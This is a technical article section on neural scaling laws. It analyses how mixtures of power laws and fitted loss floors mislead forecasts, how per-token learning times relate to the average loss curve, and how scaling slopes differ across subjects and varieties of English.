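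The experiment mixes the covariances of the two domains, which describe how their features vary, and trains a single learner on the mixture rather than adding two losses. If two losses with exponents 0.57 and 0.71 were added, starting in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the local exponent would be 0.62 at first and still 0.59 three orders of magnitude later. A curve that already followed the smaller exponent would therefore have switched sooner than the sum allows. It follows from algebra that the smallest exponent comes to dominate a sum of losses, but an experiment would be needed to show whether a model trained on mixed text behaves like such a sum. Bi and Calhoun acknowledge that they ran no tests on real datasets.

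### A continuous spread of exponents

With many components, it may be more realistic to replace the sum by an integral over a density c(a) of exponents. Suppose that the smallest exponent is m and that just above it the density behaves like (a − m)^(k−1). Writing u = a − m turns each power law into x^(-m) e^(-u ln x). The gamma-function identity from the previous section then applies, with ln x in place of x:

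R(x) ≈ constant × x^(-m) / (ln x)^k

The sum approaches a power law with the smallest exponent, m, divided by ln x raised to a power k. Its local exponent is about m + k/ln x, which approaches m very slowly as x grows.

If the exponents are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.25, then k = 1 and the local exponent is 0.150 at x = 1, 0.128 at 10^3, 0.109 at 10^6 and 0.095 at 10^9. In the two-component example, it had already fallen to 0.053 at 10^9. The local exponent of the continuous mixture does eventually approach the smallest exponent, 0.05, but it comes within 0.01 only at about ln x = 100, or a scale of about 10^43, and no one will train a model that large.

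The same behavior appears in physics, in the bursts in which a stressed solid gives way. In *Avalanche size distributions in mean field plastic yielding models* (2015), the distribution of burst sizes combines power laws with a continuous range of exponents. Its local exponent falls so slowly that the change becomes noticeable only at extremely large sizes, and an observer would report a single value between 1.1 and 1.2.

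Power laws with widely different exponents can therefore add up to a smooth curve with an almost constant slope. That slope is an average over the components that still contribute noticeably to the sum, and no single component needs to have it.

### Two forecasts from the same curve

The table gives the true total for the two-component example and two forecasts by an analyst who has measured the losses but doesn't know how the example was made. The first forecast is a pure power law through the losses at x = 1 and x = 10^3. The second is a power law plus a floor, through the losses at x = 1, 10^3 and 10^6.

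| Scale x | True total | Pure power law | Power law plus floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10^3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10^6 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 10^9 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 10^12 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The pure power law has an exponent of 0.118 and predicts a loss of 0.39 at 10^6, where the true loss is 0.53. Canale proves that this underestimation occurs for mixtures in general. A straight line fitted by least squares on log-log axes has a slope that is a weighted average of the local exponents in the fitted range. For a mixture, the line is steeper than the curve at the upper end of the fitted range, and it predicts too low a loss everywhere beyond that range.

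The other formula errs in the opposite direction. Fitting it gives a floor of 0.37, although the true curve has none, and an exponent of 0.166, which is larger than the local exponent anywhere on the fitted range. The fit is within 2% of the true curve at every scale from 1 to 10^6, so most analysts would accept it. But at 10^9 it predicts a loss of 0.42, while the true loss is 0.36, which is already below the fitted floor.

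A bend caused by a mixture can thus make a forecaster expect too much or too little progress, depending on whether the formula has a floor and which way the curve bends. In the four-exponential example of the previous section, the slope was rising, and the same kind of fit put the floor below the real one.

### A floor is a component with exponent zero

A constant is a power law with exponent zero, so a loss with a floor is a mixture whose slowest component never shrinks. A component with an exponent of 0.05 shrinks by only 11% when scale increases tenfold, so over a short range it is easy to mistake for a floor.

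Because of this, the formulas for the average and the variance also hold for the total loss, with the floor counted as one of the components. Ignatov uses them to derive a ceiling on the floor. Let ā be the average exponent in the total loss, V the variance and s_0 the floor's share. Only the other components contribute to the average, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ā² ≤ (1 − s_0)(ā² + V). Rearranging,

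s_0 ≤ V / (ā² + V)

An analyst can read ā from the slope of the total loss on log-log axes and V from how fast that slope flattens. In the two-component example, the ceiling is 0.62 nats at x = 1, 0.39 at 10^3, 0.20 at 10^6 and 0.06 at 10^9, although the true floor is zero. In the usual formula, one power law plus a constant, the constant always equals the ceiling, so using this formula means assuming that the floor is as high as the slope and the bend allow.

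Ignatov fitted the usual formula to simulated error curves that had no floor, with data points arranged as in a typical published curve. Depending on the shape of the simulated mixture, the fit attributed anything from 1% to 98% of the error to a floor. In a collection of 117 published curves of AI model error against resources used, the median share attributed to a floor was 96%, but a curve without a floor can also give that result. The ceiling was not a useful test on these data. A simple estimate suggested that 89 of the 117 published curves exceeded it, but about 100 out of every 117 simulated curves also appeared to exceed it, although they satisfied it by construction. Ignatov compares a floor to the "cure fraction" in a medical trial, the patients who will never relapse. With limited follow-up, a trial can't distinguish them from patients who will relapse late.

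Language-model data show the same ambiguity. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained Transformers with up to 2.6 billion parameters on web text, over about four decades of compute. For AdamW, a standard optimizer, they compared one power law plus a floor with two power laws plus a floor, and they counted compute in two ways:

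| Compute count | Formula | Exponents | Floor | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With embeddings | One power law | 0.074 | 1.04 | 99.71% |
| With embeddings | Two power laws | 0.211 and 0.030 | 0.11 | 99.996% |
| Without embeddings | One power law | 0.065 | 0.99 | 99.98% |
| Without embeddings | Two power laws | 0.125 and 0.034 | 0.11 | 99.98% |

At least part of the bend came from how compute was counted. The upper half of the table appears to give good evidence for a mixture, but that evidence disappears in the lower half, where the count excludes the embedding parameters. There, the two formulas fit equally well, and the larger exponent drops from 0.211 to 0.125.

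The data can't settle the remaining choice between a floor of 0.99 and one of 0.11, so the estimated floor is a poor guide to the limit of progress. For many forecasts, though, the choice makes little difference. Both formulas in the lower half give about 2.50 nats at the largest run, and their predictions differ by only about 0.03 nats after another thousandfold increase in compute and by about 0.09 after a millionfold increase.

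Ferbach and colleagues also read the losses of OpenAI's GPT-4 series off a published graph that covers about ten decades of compute. One power law plus a floor explained 99.99% of the variance, with an exponent of 0.12. The best fit of the same form to the two-component example, sampled once per decade over ten decades, explains about 99.8%. This rough comparison is some evidence against a mixture as wide as the example's with no floor, but little evidence for or against narrower mixtures.

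The exponent that fits best may also not predict best. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, pretrained an image model on up to 500 million examples and measured its error on a second image task. When the error floor was fitted as a free parameter, exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the curve almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion examples.

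More small-scale runs don't necessarily give a reliable estimate of the floor. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), each estimate of the scaling law used 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed near the data, and small-scale laws extrapolated successfully by a factor of ten. But the estimated floors varied greatly between samples, so comparing distant extrapolations mostly means comparing guesses about the floor.

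Comparisons between exponents can be more robust to uncertainty about the loss floor than the exponents themselves. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits text loss and combined text-and-image loss over about a tenfold range of compute, where the estimated exponent depends strongly on the assumed floor. Lowering the floors reduced every exponent. But even with floors at 5% of their fitted values, the exponent for the combined loss was 0.144 in one of the two model designs, about twice the 0.073 for text.

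### Which bends rule out a mixture

One way to avoid the problem is to compare differences between losses, because the floor cancels. If the curve is one power law plus a floor, each time scale is multiplied by the same amount, the improvement is a constant fraction of the previous one. In a mixture, that fraction moves closer to one as scale grows. In the two-component example, successive thousandfold increases in scale bring 32%, 49% and then 63% of the improvement from the increase before. Three points give only one such ratio, which is why a power law plus a floor could pass through them exactly. A fourth point would have given a second, different ratio, showing that the fitted floor was false.

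The test is much harder with realistic data. Over the first four decades of the example, the ratio between successive tenfold steps rises only from 0.63 to 0.69, and errors of 1% in the measured losses are enough to hide that rise. Fitting all the exponents directly is no easier. Zhao and Ren show that the problem is ill-conditioned when the models cover a narrow range of sizes, because power laws with similar exponents are nearly interchangeable there and small errors cause large forecast errors. They use differences to remove the floor and get a stable starting point for the fit.

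Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to differences in loss between pairs of runs. In each pair, one run had at least as much of both resources as the other and a lower loss. Their error in distant extrapolation fell from 2.5% to 0.8% on one set of runs and from 5.2% to 3.7% on another. A poorly determined floor evidently caused much of the error, at least on the first set.

Steepening of the total loss on log-log axes is more informative than flattening, because no fixed sum of power laws with positive coefficients can produce it, with or without a floor. Checking the total loss requires no estimate of the floor, but it may miss steepening in the reducible loss, because a real floor flattens the total. Checking the reducible loss is more sensitive, provided that the floor estimate is right. Subtracting too high a floor creates false steepening. For example, subtracting 0.30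 nats from the two-component example makes the apparent exponent rise from 0.13 between 10^3 and 10^6 to 0.20 between 10^6 and 10^9, while the true exponent falls from 0.07 to 0.06. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that fitting a line to the reducible loss requires an extremely accurate estimate of the floor, particularly in the tail.

Canale recommends reporting the slopes between neighboring model sizes alongside the single fitted exponent. If those slopes steepen as models grow, across a range of plausible floors, a fixed mixture of power laws does not explain them. The components may not be power laws, as when a finite list of skills runs out, or the developer may have changed the data or the training method between runs.

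Small models may also be below the range where a component's power law holds. Zhao and Ren analyze a simplified learner whose loss contains a main power law and two corrections that shrink faster, one of them negative. The local exponent can then start below its final value, rise above it and fall back toward it. If two of the exponents equal the same value p, their terms merge into x^(-p) ln x, whose local exponent, p − 1/ln x, rises slowly toward p. A component's own reducible loss can't be negative, so terms like these describe deviations within one component rather than an average over several.

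Some loss curves flatten too suddenly to be explained by a mixture of power laws. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that loss curves typically flatten abruptly early in training, with nearly straight segments on either side of the bend. By the variance limit, a local exponent can fall from 0.5 to 0.1 within one decade only if the largest and smallest component exponents differ by at least 0.83. A sharper bend would require an even wider spread, so a change in how the model learns is a more plausible cause than a fixed sum of power laws.

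## Splitting a language model's loss by skill and by token

Researchers have to record a language model's loss on each token to find out what makes up the total. Michaud and colleagues did this for a family of small models in 2023, and a much larger study followed in 2026. Both found tokens whose loss drops suddenly at some scale. These drops are good evidence that different tokens improve at different scales, but nobody has yet used them to predict the scaling exponent.

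### Exponents in the toy task

The toy task with 500 parity subtasks and a = 0.4 is the most favorable case for the theory, because Michaud and colleagues set the frequency of every component. Even there, the exponent in training steps was about 0.45, whereas the theory gives 0.29.

One reason is that the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected. The time to learn a subtask of frequency p grew as p^(-0.81), not as 1/p. Correcting for this raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. Much of the rest is probably because the list has only 500 subtasks. After the network learns n of them, the loss is roughly proportional to n^(-0.4) − 500^(-0.4), so the local exponent in n is already 0.51 at n = 10. Combined with the faster learning, this gives 0.45. The exact match is a coincidence, because the local exponent keeps rising as the network learns more subtasks.

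The other exponents also differed from the theory's predictions when the researchers varied *a*. The parameter exponent was smaller than *a* when *a* was small, and larger when *a* was large. The data exponent was well above its predicted value for small *a*, even though the number of subtasks the network could learn from D examples grew about as predicted. Michaud and colleagues suspect they stopped training before the network had learned some of the subtasks. So even someone who knew the frequency of every component would have mispredicted these exponents, with an error of about a third for training steps.

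### Single tokens in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens from the test portion of The Pile, the text collection on which the models had trained. The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan's group had found. They left out the largest model, which did not fit the power law.

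Token losses don't bunch around two values, as they would if every token went from one fixed loss to another in a single step. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them, but these tokens add very little to the average loss. Most of the average comes from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats, which the model gave a probability between 3% and 0.1%.

On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but on most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call a token "monogenic" if predicting it depends on one skill and "polygenic" if it depends on many, each of which lowers the loss a little when the model learns it.

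This interpretation assumes that skills are discrete, which the researchers say is probably their riskiest assumption. They concede that a smooth process might explain gradual curves more simply than a large number of hidden steps. The abrupt curves are also uncertain, because each has only seven points, from one training run per model size, and a sudden drop could be chance variation between runs. Several runs at each size, started from different random seeds, would have distinguished real drops from chance variation.

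The exponents for training steps also fit the theory poorly. With a parameter exponent of 0.083, the theory predicts 0.077 for steps. The measured values were lower, between 0.037 and 0.06, whereas the toy task's exponent was higher than predicted. One possible reason for the low values is that a model of fixed size runs out of capacity during training, which flattens its loss curve.

### Grouping tokens by the skill they need

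The theory also requires skill frequencies to follow Zipf's law, which can't be tested without a list of skills. Michaud and colleagues tried to compile one automatically from gradients. A token's gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would alter the model's loss on that token fastest. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should be similar.

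"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" applied this method to the 19-million-parameter model because it takes a lot of computation. The paper selected 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning that the model gave the right token a probability above 90%, and excluded tokens that the model could get right by copying a phrase from earlier in the text. It then computed the similarity of every pair of gradients and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into groups. With 400 groups, many made sense. In most groups, the right token was the same throughout, and the model predicted it each time for the same recognizable reason. Another group contained different tokens that each continued a numbered sequence, which requires adding one to the last number.

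If skill frequencies follow Zipf's law, a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of −(a+1), or −1.08 here. The plot depends on how many groups the algorithm is set to make, and no number is obviously right. The researchers therefore drew the curves for many choices and measured a slope of −1.24 for their outer envelope between ranks 100 and 1,000.

They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, based on a simulation in which they ran the same procedure on artificial gradients from groups with a known slope and found errors of about 0.2. The error was larger when they applied the method to a network trained on the toy task, where they got about −1.1 instead of the true slope of −1.4.

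The parameter exponent is the amount by which the slope is steeper than −1, so an error of 0.2 in a slope of −1.24 is almost as large as the exponent itself, 0.24. Slopes between −1.04 and −1.44 correspond to exponents between 0.04 and 0.44, a range that includes both the 0.076 of Kaplan's group and the 0.34 of the original Chinchilla fit. The measurement therefore can't distinguish between any of the published values. If the method flattened the slope as much here as it did in the toy task, the true exponent would be 0.54.

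The expected slope of −1.08 is uncertain. Barkeshli's group found that leaving out the loss floor nearly halves the exponent for Pythia models. If the same is true of the exponent of 0.083, the expected slope is about −1.16, which is closer to the measured one. The result is also limited because the smallest model already predicted all 10,000 tokens confidently. The groups therefore describe skills that model had learned, but the scaling law for larger models depends on the skills it had not.

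### A learning time for every token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, dropped the attempt to identify skills and asked only when the loss on each token falls. They ran more than 110 training runs along three axes:

| What grows | Runs | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1, plus 2 repeats | 1.5 billion parameters | up to 300 billion tokens |
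| Training data | 50 | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 0.42 to 5.00 billion operations per token |

The largest model and the largest dataset come from different experiments, with the 6-billion-parameter models each trained on only 10 billion tokens. The training text mixed Chinese, English, mathematics, reasoning, books, papers and code. When varying data or model size, the researchers tuned the settings at each scale and used the best results, as is usual in scaling studies.

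To each token's loss they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from one plateau to another:

loss_i(x) = low_i + Δ_i / (1 + e^(λ_i (x − τ_i)))

Here low_i is the final plateau, Δ_i is the size of the drop, λ_i is its sharpness and τ_i is its center, which is the token's learning time. Wang and colleagues use this curve to extract the main drop from a noisy record, without claiming that losses follow it exactly. They let Δ_i be negative so that the fit can also describe a token on which the model gets worse.

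In repeated runs that differed only in their random seeds, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time and in much the same way. This partly answers the doubt about noise in the Pythia curves. Tokens differed mainly in when their loss dropped, and the number of tokens whose loss dropped at each step fell roughly as a power law over training.

The researchers then tried to rebuild the slope of the total loss from the learning times alone. The slope of a sigmoid is a bell-shaped pulse centered on its learning time. They shifted all the pulses to a common center, averaged them into one standard pulse, and placed a copy of it at each token's learning time. The sum of the copies closely matched the measured slope of the validation loss on all three axes, even though it left out all differences between tokens in how far and how sharply their losses dropped.

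The appendix tests whether the standard pulse hides differences between kinds of text. Across seven categories, including general web text, mathematics and code, the median size of a drop was within 5% of the overall median, and the median sharpness was within 16%. The average pulse in each category had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall one, where 1 means an identical shape. This measure is lenient, since two bell curves still score about 0.96 when one is 50% wider than the other. But the medians are also evidence that kinds of text differ more in when their tokens drop than in the size or sharpness of the drops. Tokens from books, papers and general web text dropped earliest on average, followed by those from mathematics and factual text, and then those from reasoning, question answering and code.

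To check that the result didn't depend on one setup, Wang and colleagues also trained a 19-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, using several training mixes and two tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Across the four combinations, the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the slope of the loss.

### What the reconstruction proves

Wang and colleagues conclude that the power law comes mainly from the distribution of learning times. As a description this is correct, but it would be correct for a loss curve of any shape. Suppose that the loss on token i falls by Δ_i in a single step at τ_i. At scale x, the loss still to be removed is the sum of the drops that lie ahead, divided by the number of tokens n:

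L(x) − L(∞) = (1/n) × (sum of Δ_i over all tokens with τ_i > x)

Between x and x + dx, the total falls by exactly the drops whose learning times lie in that interval. If the average drop, Δ, is the same size early and late, then

−dL/dx = Δ p(x)

where p(x) is the density of learning times at x. The slope of the total loss and the distribution of learning times are then the same curve, apart from a constant factor. If the reducible loss is A x^(-a), the density has to be (aA/Δ) x^(-(a+1)). Drops with some width blur this slightly without changing the argument.

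In one of the study's experiments, the researchers trained a small Transformer on arithmetic problems of ten lengths, all equally common. The model learned the short problems first and the long ones last, and its average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of as a power law. Reconstructing the loss from learning times worked as well here as it did for language. The method's success on language therefore can't explain why the loss there follows a power law, because we would still need to know why the learning times follow one.

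The drops don't even have to be narrow for the exponent to come out right. Suppose that each token's loss falls gradually, in proportion to some function f(x/τ), so that tokens with later learning times also take proportionally longer. With the same distribution of learning times, the total is proportional to

∫ τ^(-(a+1)) f(x/τ) dτ = x^(-a) ∫ u^(a-1) f(u) du

The exponent is *a* for any f that eventually falls faster than u^(-a). If f falls more slowly, the second integral is infinite and the long tails of individual tokens determine the exponent.

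The single-token curves level off after the drop, which is evidence against the explanation that the total loss follows a power law because the loss on every token does. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a steady decline of a tenth of a nat per decade would be hard to see in one noisy curve. If all tokens shared such a decline, it could still account for a substantial part of the progress late in training.

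Wang and colleagues grouped tokens into 40 bins by learning time and found that the rate of loss reduction formed a pulse of similar shape in each bin. The method accounts for part of this similarity, since the slope of a sigmoid is always bell-shaped, but neither the method nor arithmetic forces the pulses' widths to agree. If learning a rare pattern were a slower version of learning a common one, late drops in loss would take proportionally more steps. A theory of how models learn rare patterns should be able to explain why the widths agree.

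A token whose loss hasn't dropped by the end of the longest run has no measured learning time, so the distribution of learning times stops at the same scale as the loss curve. Using the reconstruction to forecast beyond that scale requires the same assumption as extending the loss curve, that the power law continues.

### Predicting learning times in advance

To explain the exponent, researchers would have to predict the learning times from something other than the loss, ideally from properties of the text that they can measure before training. The earlier derivation from Zipf's law does this using frequency alone, and its prediction could fail, unlike the reconstruction. If it worked for real tokens, a forecaster could count how many rare patterns remain in the text and estimate where the line will bend or end.

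*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) found that models learn frequent tokens earlier and are less likely to forget them. These effects are stronger for tokens that are likely to follow the few words just before them. Wang and colleagues found the same trend with frequency. They also found that loss drops later on tokens that need more context, measured as the amount a model needs for its prediction to be 90% as good as with the full context. This trend continues to contexts of more than 256 tokens.

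These are relationships between averages, but the exponent depends on the whole distribution, especially its slow end. The toy task showed that small errors there matter.

Wang and colleagues sketch a reason why learning times might follow a power law. Language has levels of structure. At each level up, there are more possible patterns, by some factor g, but each one is rarer, by a factor q, and takes longer to learn, by a factor s. As written, the sketch counts patterns, and the number of patterns *grows* with learning time. To get a number of tokens that falls, one also has to weight each pattern by how often it occurs. The share of tokens that depend on a given level is then proportional to (g/q)^level, and the loss falls with an exponent of

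ln(q/g) / ln s

This gives a power law if q is larger than g, but the exponent could be almost anything. Suppose the number of patterns doubles at each level. If each pattern is 2.2 times rarer than those at the previous level and takes 2.2 times as long to learn, the exponent is 0.12. If both factors are 2.5, it is 0.24. Without measured values of g, q and s, the sketch shows only that a power law is plausible. A later section discusses a theory that derives an exponent from measured statistics of language.

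### Choosing training data by learning time

The better evidence that learning times add information beyond the loss curve comes from using them to choose training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model, estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens, and scored each text sample by the share of its tokens whose loss dropped between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more high-scoring samples and fewer low-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data.

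In a second experiment, they adjusted the data continually. They fitted a power law to each sample's loss, used it to predict which samples would improve most at each stage, and trained a new model mainly on those. After the first 1,000 steps, the speedup settled at about 1.12, so the baseline needed about 12% more training to reach the same loss. A power law can fit a sample's loss even if the loss on each token drops in a step, because a sample contains many tokens whose losses drop at different times.

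The gains were much larger on the arithmetic problems. Moving ten percentage points of the training data to problems that the model was about to learn made it reach a target loss 2.3 times as fast a quarter of the way through training, and 5.6 times as fast three quarters of the way through. The model learned problems earlier, but the height of the pulses hardly changed. It also learned problems in a similar order under different training mixes. The correlation between the order under a uniform mix and the order under a mix dominated by short problems was 0.87, although individual ranks were less reliable for late-learned problems.

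So learning times measured in one run predict something about another, but that doesn't mean choosing data this way changes the scaling exponent. If a model reaches every loss with 1.12 times less training, its curve shifts sideways on a log-log plot and keeps its slope. This lowers the reducible loss at a given step by only about 1% with an exponent of 0.1, and about 3% with an exponent of 0.3. The exponent would change only if the speedup kept growing with scale. The speedup grew during training on the arithmetic problems, but on real text it leveled off in a run of 5 billion tokens.

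### One drop or several

The two studies seem to disagree about how the loss on a typical token falls. Michaud and colleagues saw most tokens improve at several model sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues describe one main drop per token.

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. A sigmoid has only one drop, so if the loss on a token falls in two stages, the fit either merges them into one wide drop or follows only the larger one. The 50 example curves in the 2026 paper don't show how common such tokens are, because the researchers picked them for their strong signal. A close match between the average of all the fits and the average loss doesn't show this either, because each fit has four adjustable numbers and the errors on individual tokens can cancel in the average.

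The Pythia models also cover a wider range of sizes, a factor of more than 300 compared with about 10 for the 60 models of the later study. A token whose loss drops at three sizes across the wider range would often show only one drop in the narrower range. Anyone could check this with the loss curves that Wang and colleagues have released for a million tokens, by fitting one, two and three drops to the same tokens and comparing how well each fit predicts held-out checkpoints.

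Whether a token's loss falls in one drop or several matters little for the shape of the average loss curve. If it falls in several, one can count drops instead of tokens, and the distribution of drops still mirrors the slope of the total loss. The difference matters more for predicting what a model will be able to do. A model learns a token with one drop at a definite scale, whereas its loss on a token with many drops declines gradually. If most tokens that still have high losses improve gradually, it will usually be a mistake to look for a single scale at which a model acquires a skill.

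### When gains on some tokens cost others

Chang, Tu and Bergen found that the loss on individual tokens often rises suddenly during training, as well as falling suddenly, and that both kinds of change are surprisingly consistent across training runs. Some of the deterioration is therefore systematic. The models discussed so far leave it out, because in them a skill stays learned once the network has learned it.

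*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* gives this a central role. The study starts from the abrupt early flattening of loss curves mentioned in the previous section, which it calls loss deceleration. The researchers trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for about 260,000 steps, and added the published loss curves of two larger models from OLMo, an open family of language models. They fitted two straight segments with a smooth join to each curve, without subtracting a floor:

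| Model | Slope before the bend | Slope after the bend | Loss at the bend (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.17 | 0.013 | 4.05 |
| 78 million | 0.21 | 0.020 | 3.38 |
| 472 million | 0.23 | 0.035 | 3.16 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.27 | 0.034 | 2.86 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.64 |

The bend came after roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps in every model. Larger models reached a lower loss by then and generally improved faster afterwards.

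To see what changes at the bend, the researchers compared the loss on each token at step t with its loss at step 2t. They measured how far the changes cancel:

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / (sum of their absolute sizes)

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if improvements and deteriorations balance exactly. During deceleration, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. Improvements therefore fell from 75% of all the movement in token losses to 52.5%, and deteriorations on other tokens undid nearly all of the gain, a state called zero-sum learning. The rise in D alone slows the fall in average loss by a factor of ten. The average size of the change on each token also shrank, from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, but that accounts for only a factor of 1.5.

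The comparison of ten with 1.5 is again partly arithmetic, because the net change is by definition the average movement multiplied by 1 − D. If the loss stops falling while token losses keep changing, D must rise. The measurement rules out one explanation for the slower progress, that token losses have stopped changing, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The researchers attribute this to the tokens' gradients, which increasingly oppose one another as the bend approaches, so that a parameter change that helps one token hurts another. They also showed that, after the bend, small parameter updates change token losses almost exactly as expected from the gradients, so opposed gradients do lead to opposed changes in loss. It remains unclear why the gradients become opposed. At any minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual tokens cancel exactly, because otherwise some update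 would still lower the average. Growing opposition could therefore be a sign that the model is nearing the best it can do at its size, rather than an obstacle that better training could remove.

Cancellation is also lower when the checkpoints are further apart, so some of the deterioration is temporary. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant after the first 2,000 steps, and this probably made token losses fluctuate more than they would in a run that ends with smaller updates. A sigmoid fit smooths over such fluctuations, which may be why Wang and colleagues found orderly drops, while token losses in this study moved in both directions.

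Lasting increases in token loss are harder to reconcile with a fixed list of learning times. The reconstruction can still work if the balance between tokens whose loss rises and tokens whose loss falls stays about the same throughout training, because the standard pulse is an average over both. If the balance shifts, as it does at the bend, the same number of learning events produces less progress, and the distribution of learning times no longer matches the slope. The power-law fit in the 2026 study excludes an initial phase of training, which may be when the balance changes most.

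Cancellation also means that the components of the loss aren't independent. The sums in the previous two sections treat each component's curve as given, but if reducing the loss on one token can raise it on another, each curve depends on what else the model is learning and on the model's capacity. Among the models up to 472 million parameters, the larger ones showed less cancellation after the bend. The researchers suggest that larger models have more directions in which they can improve their prediction of one token without worsening another, which would help explain why they improve faster late in training.

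A simpler explanation for part of that advantage is that a small model should clearly run out of possible improvement sooner. In the original Chinchilla formula, a model of fixed size can't get below a loss of E + A/N^α however long it trains. This limit is about 3.2 nats for 14 million parameters and 1.9 for 7 billion, though the numbers don't transfer exactly to other text. Such a limit produces a gradual bend, so it doesn't explain why the observed bend is abrupt. Measuring cancellation in much larger models, at equal distances from their limits, would help separate the two explanations. The study couldn't include the two OLMo models in this part of the analysis because they had too few saved checkpoints from before the bend.

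## Splitting the loss by subject and by variety of language

The loss on a single token tends to fall in steps, so it is weak evidence about whether the average loss is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Researchers therefore compare larger components whose losses fall smoothly, such as academic subjects, dialects and programming languages. Most measured differences in slope are small. Where they look large, much of the difference may come from the loss floors that researchers subtracted.

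### Comparing slopes by ratio

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 Transformers for such comparisons, 85 on each of three text collections. Training each model took between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. CommonPile contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, including a lot of academic and legal writing. DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC adds synthetic rephrasings to web text. At each compute budget, they varied the balance between model size and training tokens and used the best combination.

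They then fitted the ratio of two losses. If components 1 and 2 both follow pure power laws in compute C, then

L_1(C) / L_2(C) = (c_1/c_2) C^(a_2 − a_1)

The ratio of the two losses is also a power law, and its exponent is the difference between their exponents. Anything that raises both of a model's losses by the same proportion cancels out. Held and colleagues interpret a difference only if its sign is significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the data.

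The method does not subtract a loss floor, so each exponent is an apparent one that also depends on the floor. If two components have the same true exponent but different floors, the ratio between them will change with scale.

### Academic subjects

The first comparison used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, divided into STEM, humanities (including law and philosophy), social sciences, and a miscellaneous group that includes health and business. The researchers gave the models each question with its answer options and measured the loss on the full text of the answers. They report the loss in bits per byte, which divides it by the length of the text and changes the units but not the exponents.

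Loss fell in all four groups, and the other three groups caught up with STEM:

| Training text | Humanities: gap to STEM at 10^18 and 10^20 | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29%, then under 5% | 16%, then under 5% | 19%, then under 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21%, then 12% | 8%, then 2% | 4%, then none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21%, then 4% | 9%, then none | 8%, then none |

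With Nemotron-CC, the loss on STEM fell from 2.45 to 1.56 and the loss on humanities from 3.16 to 1.61. Over a hundredfold increase in scale, the apparent exponents are therefore 0.098 and 0.146, a difference of about 0.05. The gaps in the table imply a similar difference for CommonPile but only about 0.02 for DCLM Baseline, so the difference depends on the training text as well as the subjects.

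Held and colleagues conclude that the gap between subjects narrows naturally with enough compute, but two power laws with different exponents move apart again after they cross. With the Nemotron-CC numbers, the crossing would come at about 2 × 10^20 operations, and by 10^26 the loss on humanities would be about half the loss on STEM. That seems unlikely, so the difference in slope is probably temporary or an effect of the floors. It could be temporary because the answer options appear in the prompt, and some of the early improvement may come from learning to copy them.

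Different floors could entirely explain the difference between the subjects' exponents. A shared true exponent of 0.15, with floors of 0.67 for STEM and 0.05 for humanities, would reproduce the four measured losses, and so would a shared exponent of 0.20 with floors of 0.97 and 0.59. The measurements are also noisy, since scale explained only 61% of the variance in loss with this question format.

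### Regional varieties of English

Dialects are closer to ordinary text prediction. Held and colleagues tested their models on ten national varieties from the International Corpus of English, a collection of about a million words per variety that follows the same sampling plan in each country. They used only the written part, because the spoken part was not available for the United States. Loss fell on every variety, but the gaps to U.S. English changed slightly:

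| Variety | Change relative to U.S. English per tenfold compute | Implied difference in exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | gains 0.3 to 0.5% | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Singapore | gains 0 to 0.1% | under 0.001 |
| Nigeria | loses 0.3 to 0.8% | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Sri Lanka | loses 0.5 to 0.9% | 0.002 to 0.004 |

The ranges cover the three training collections. Even differences this small can change the order of the varieties. In models trained on DCLM Baseline, the curves for Canada and Sri Lanka cross at about 3 × 10^19 operations. In those trained on CommonPile, Singapore starts behind Nigeria and overtakes it at 6 × 10^19. However, the published lead of three points for Singapore by 10^20 conflicts with the slopes in the table, at which it could gain only about 0.2 points after the crossing.

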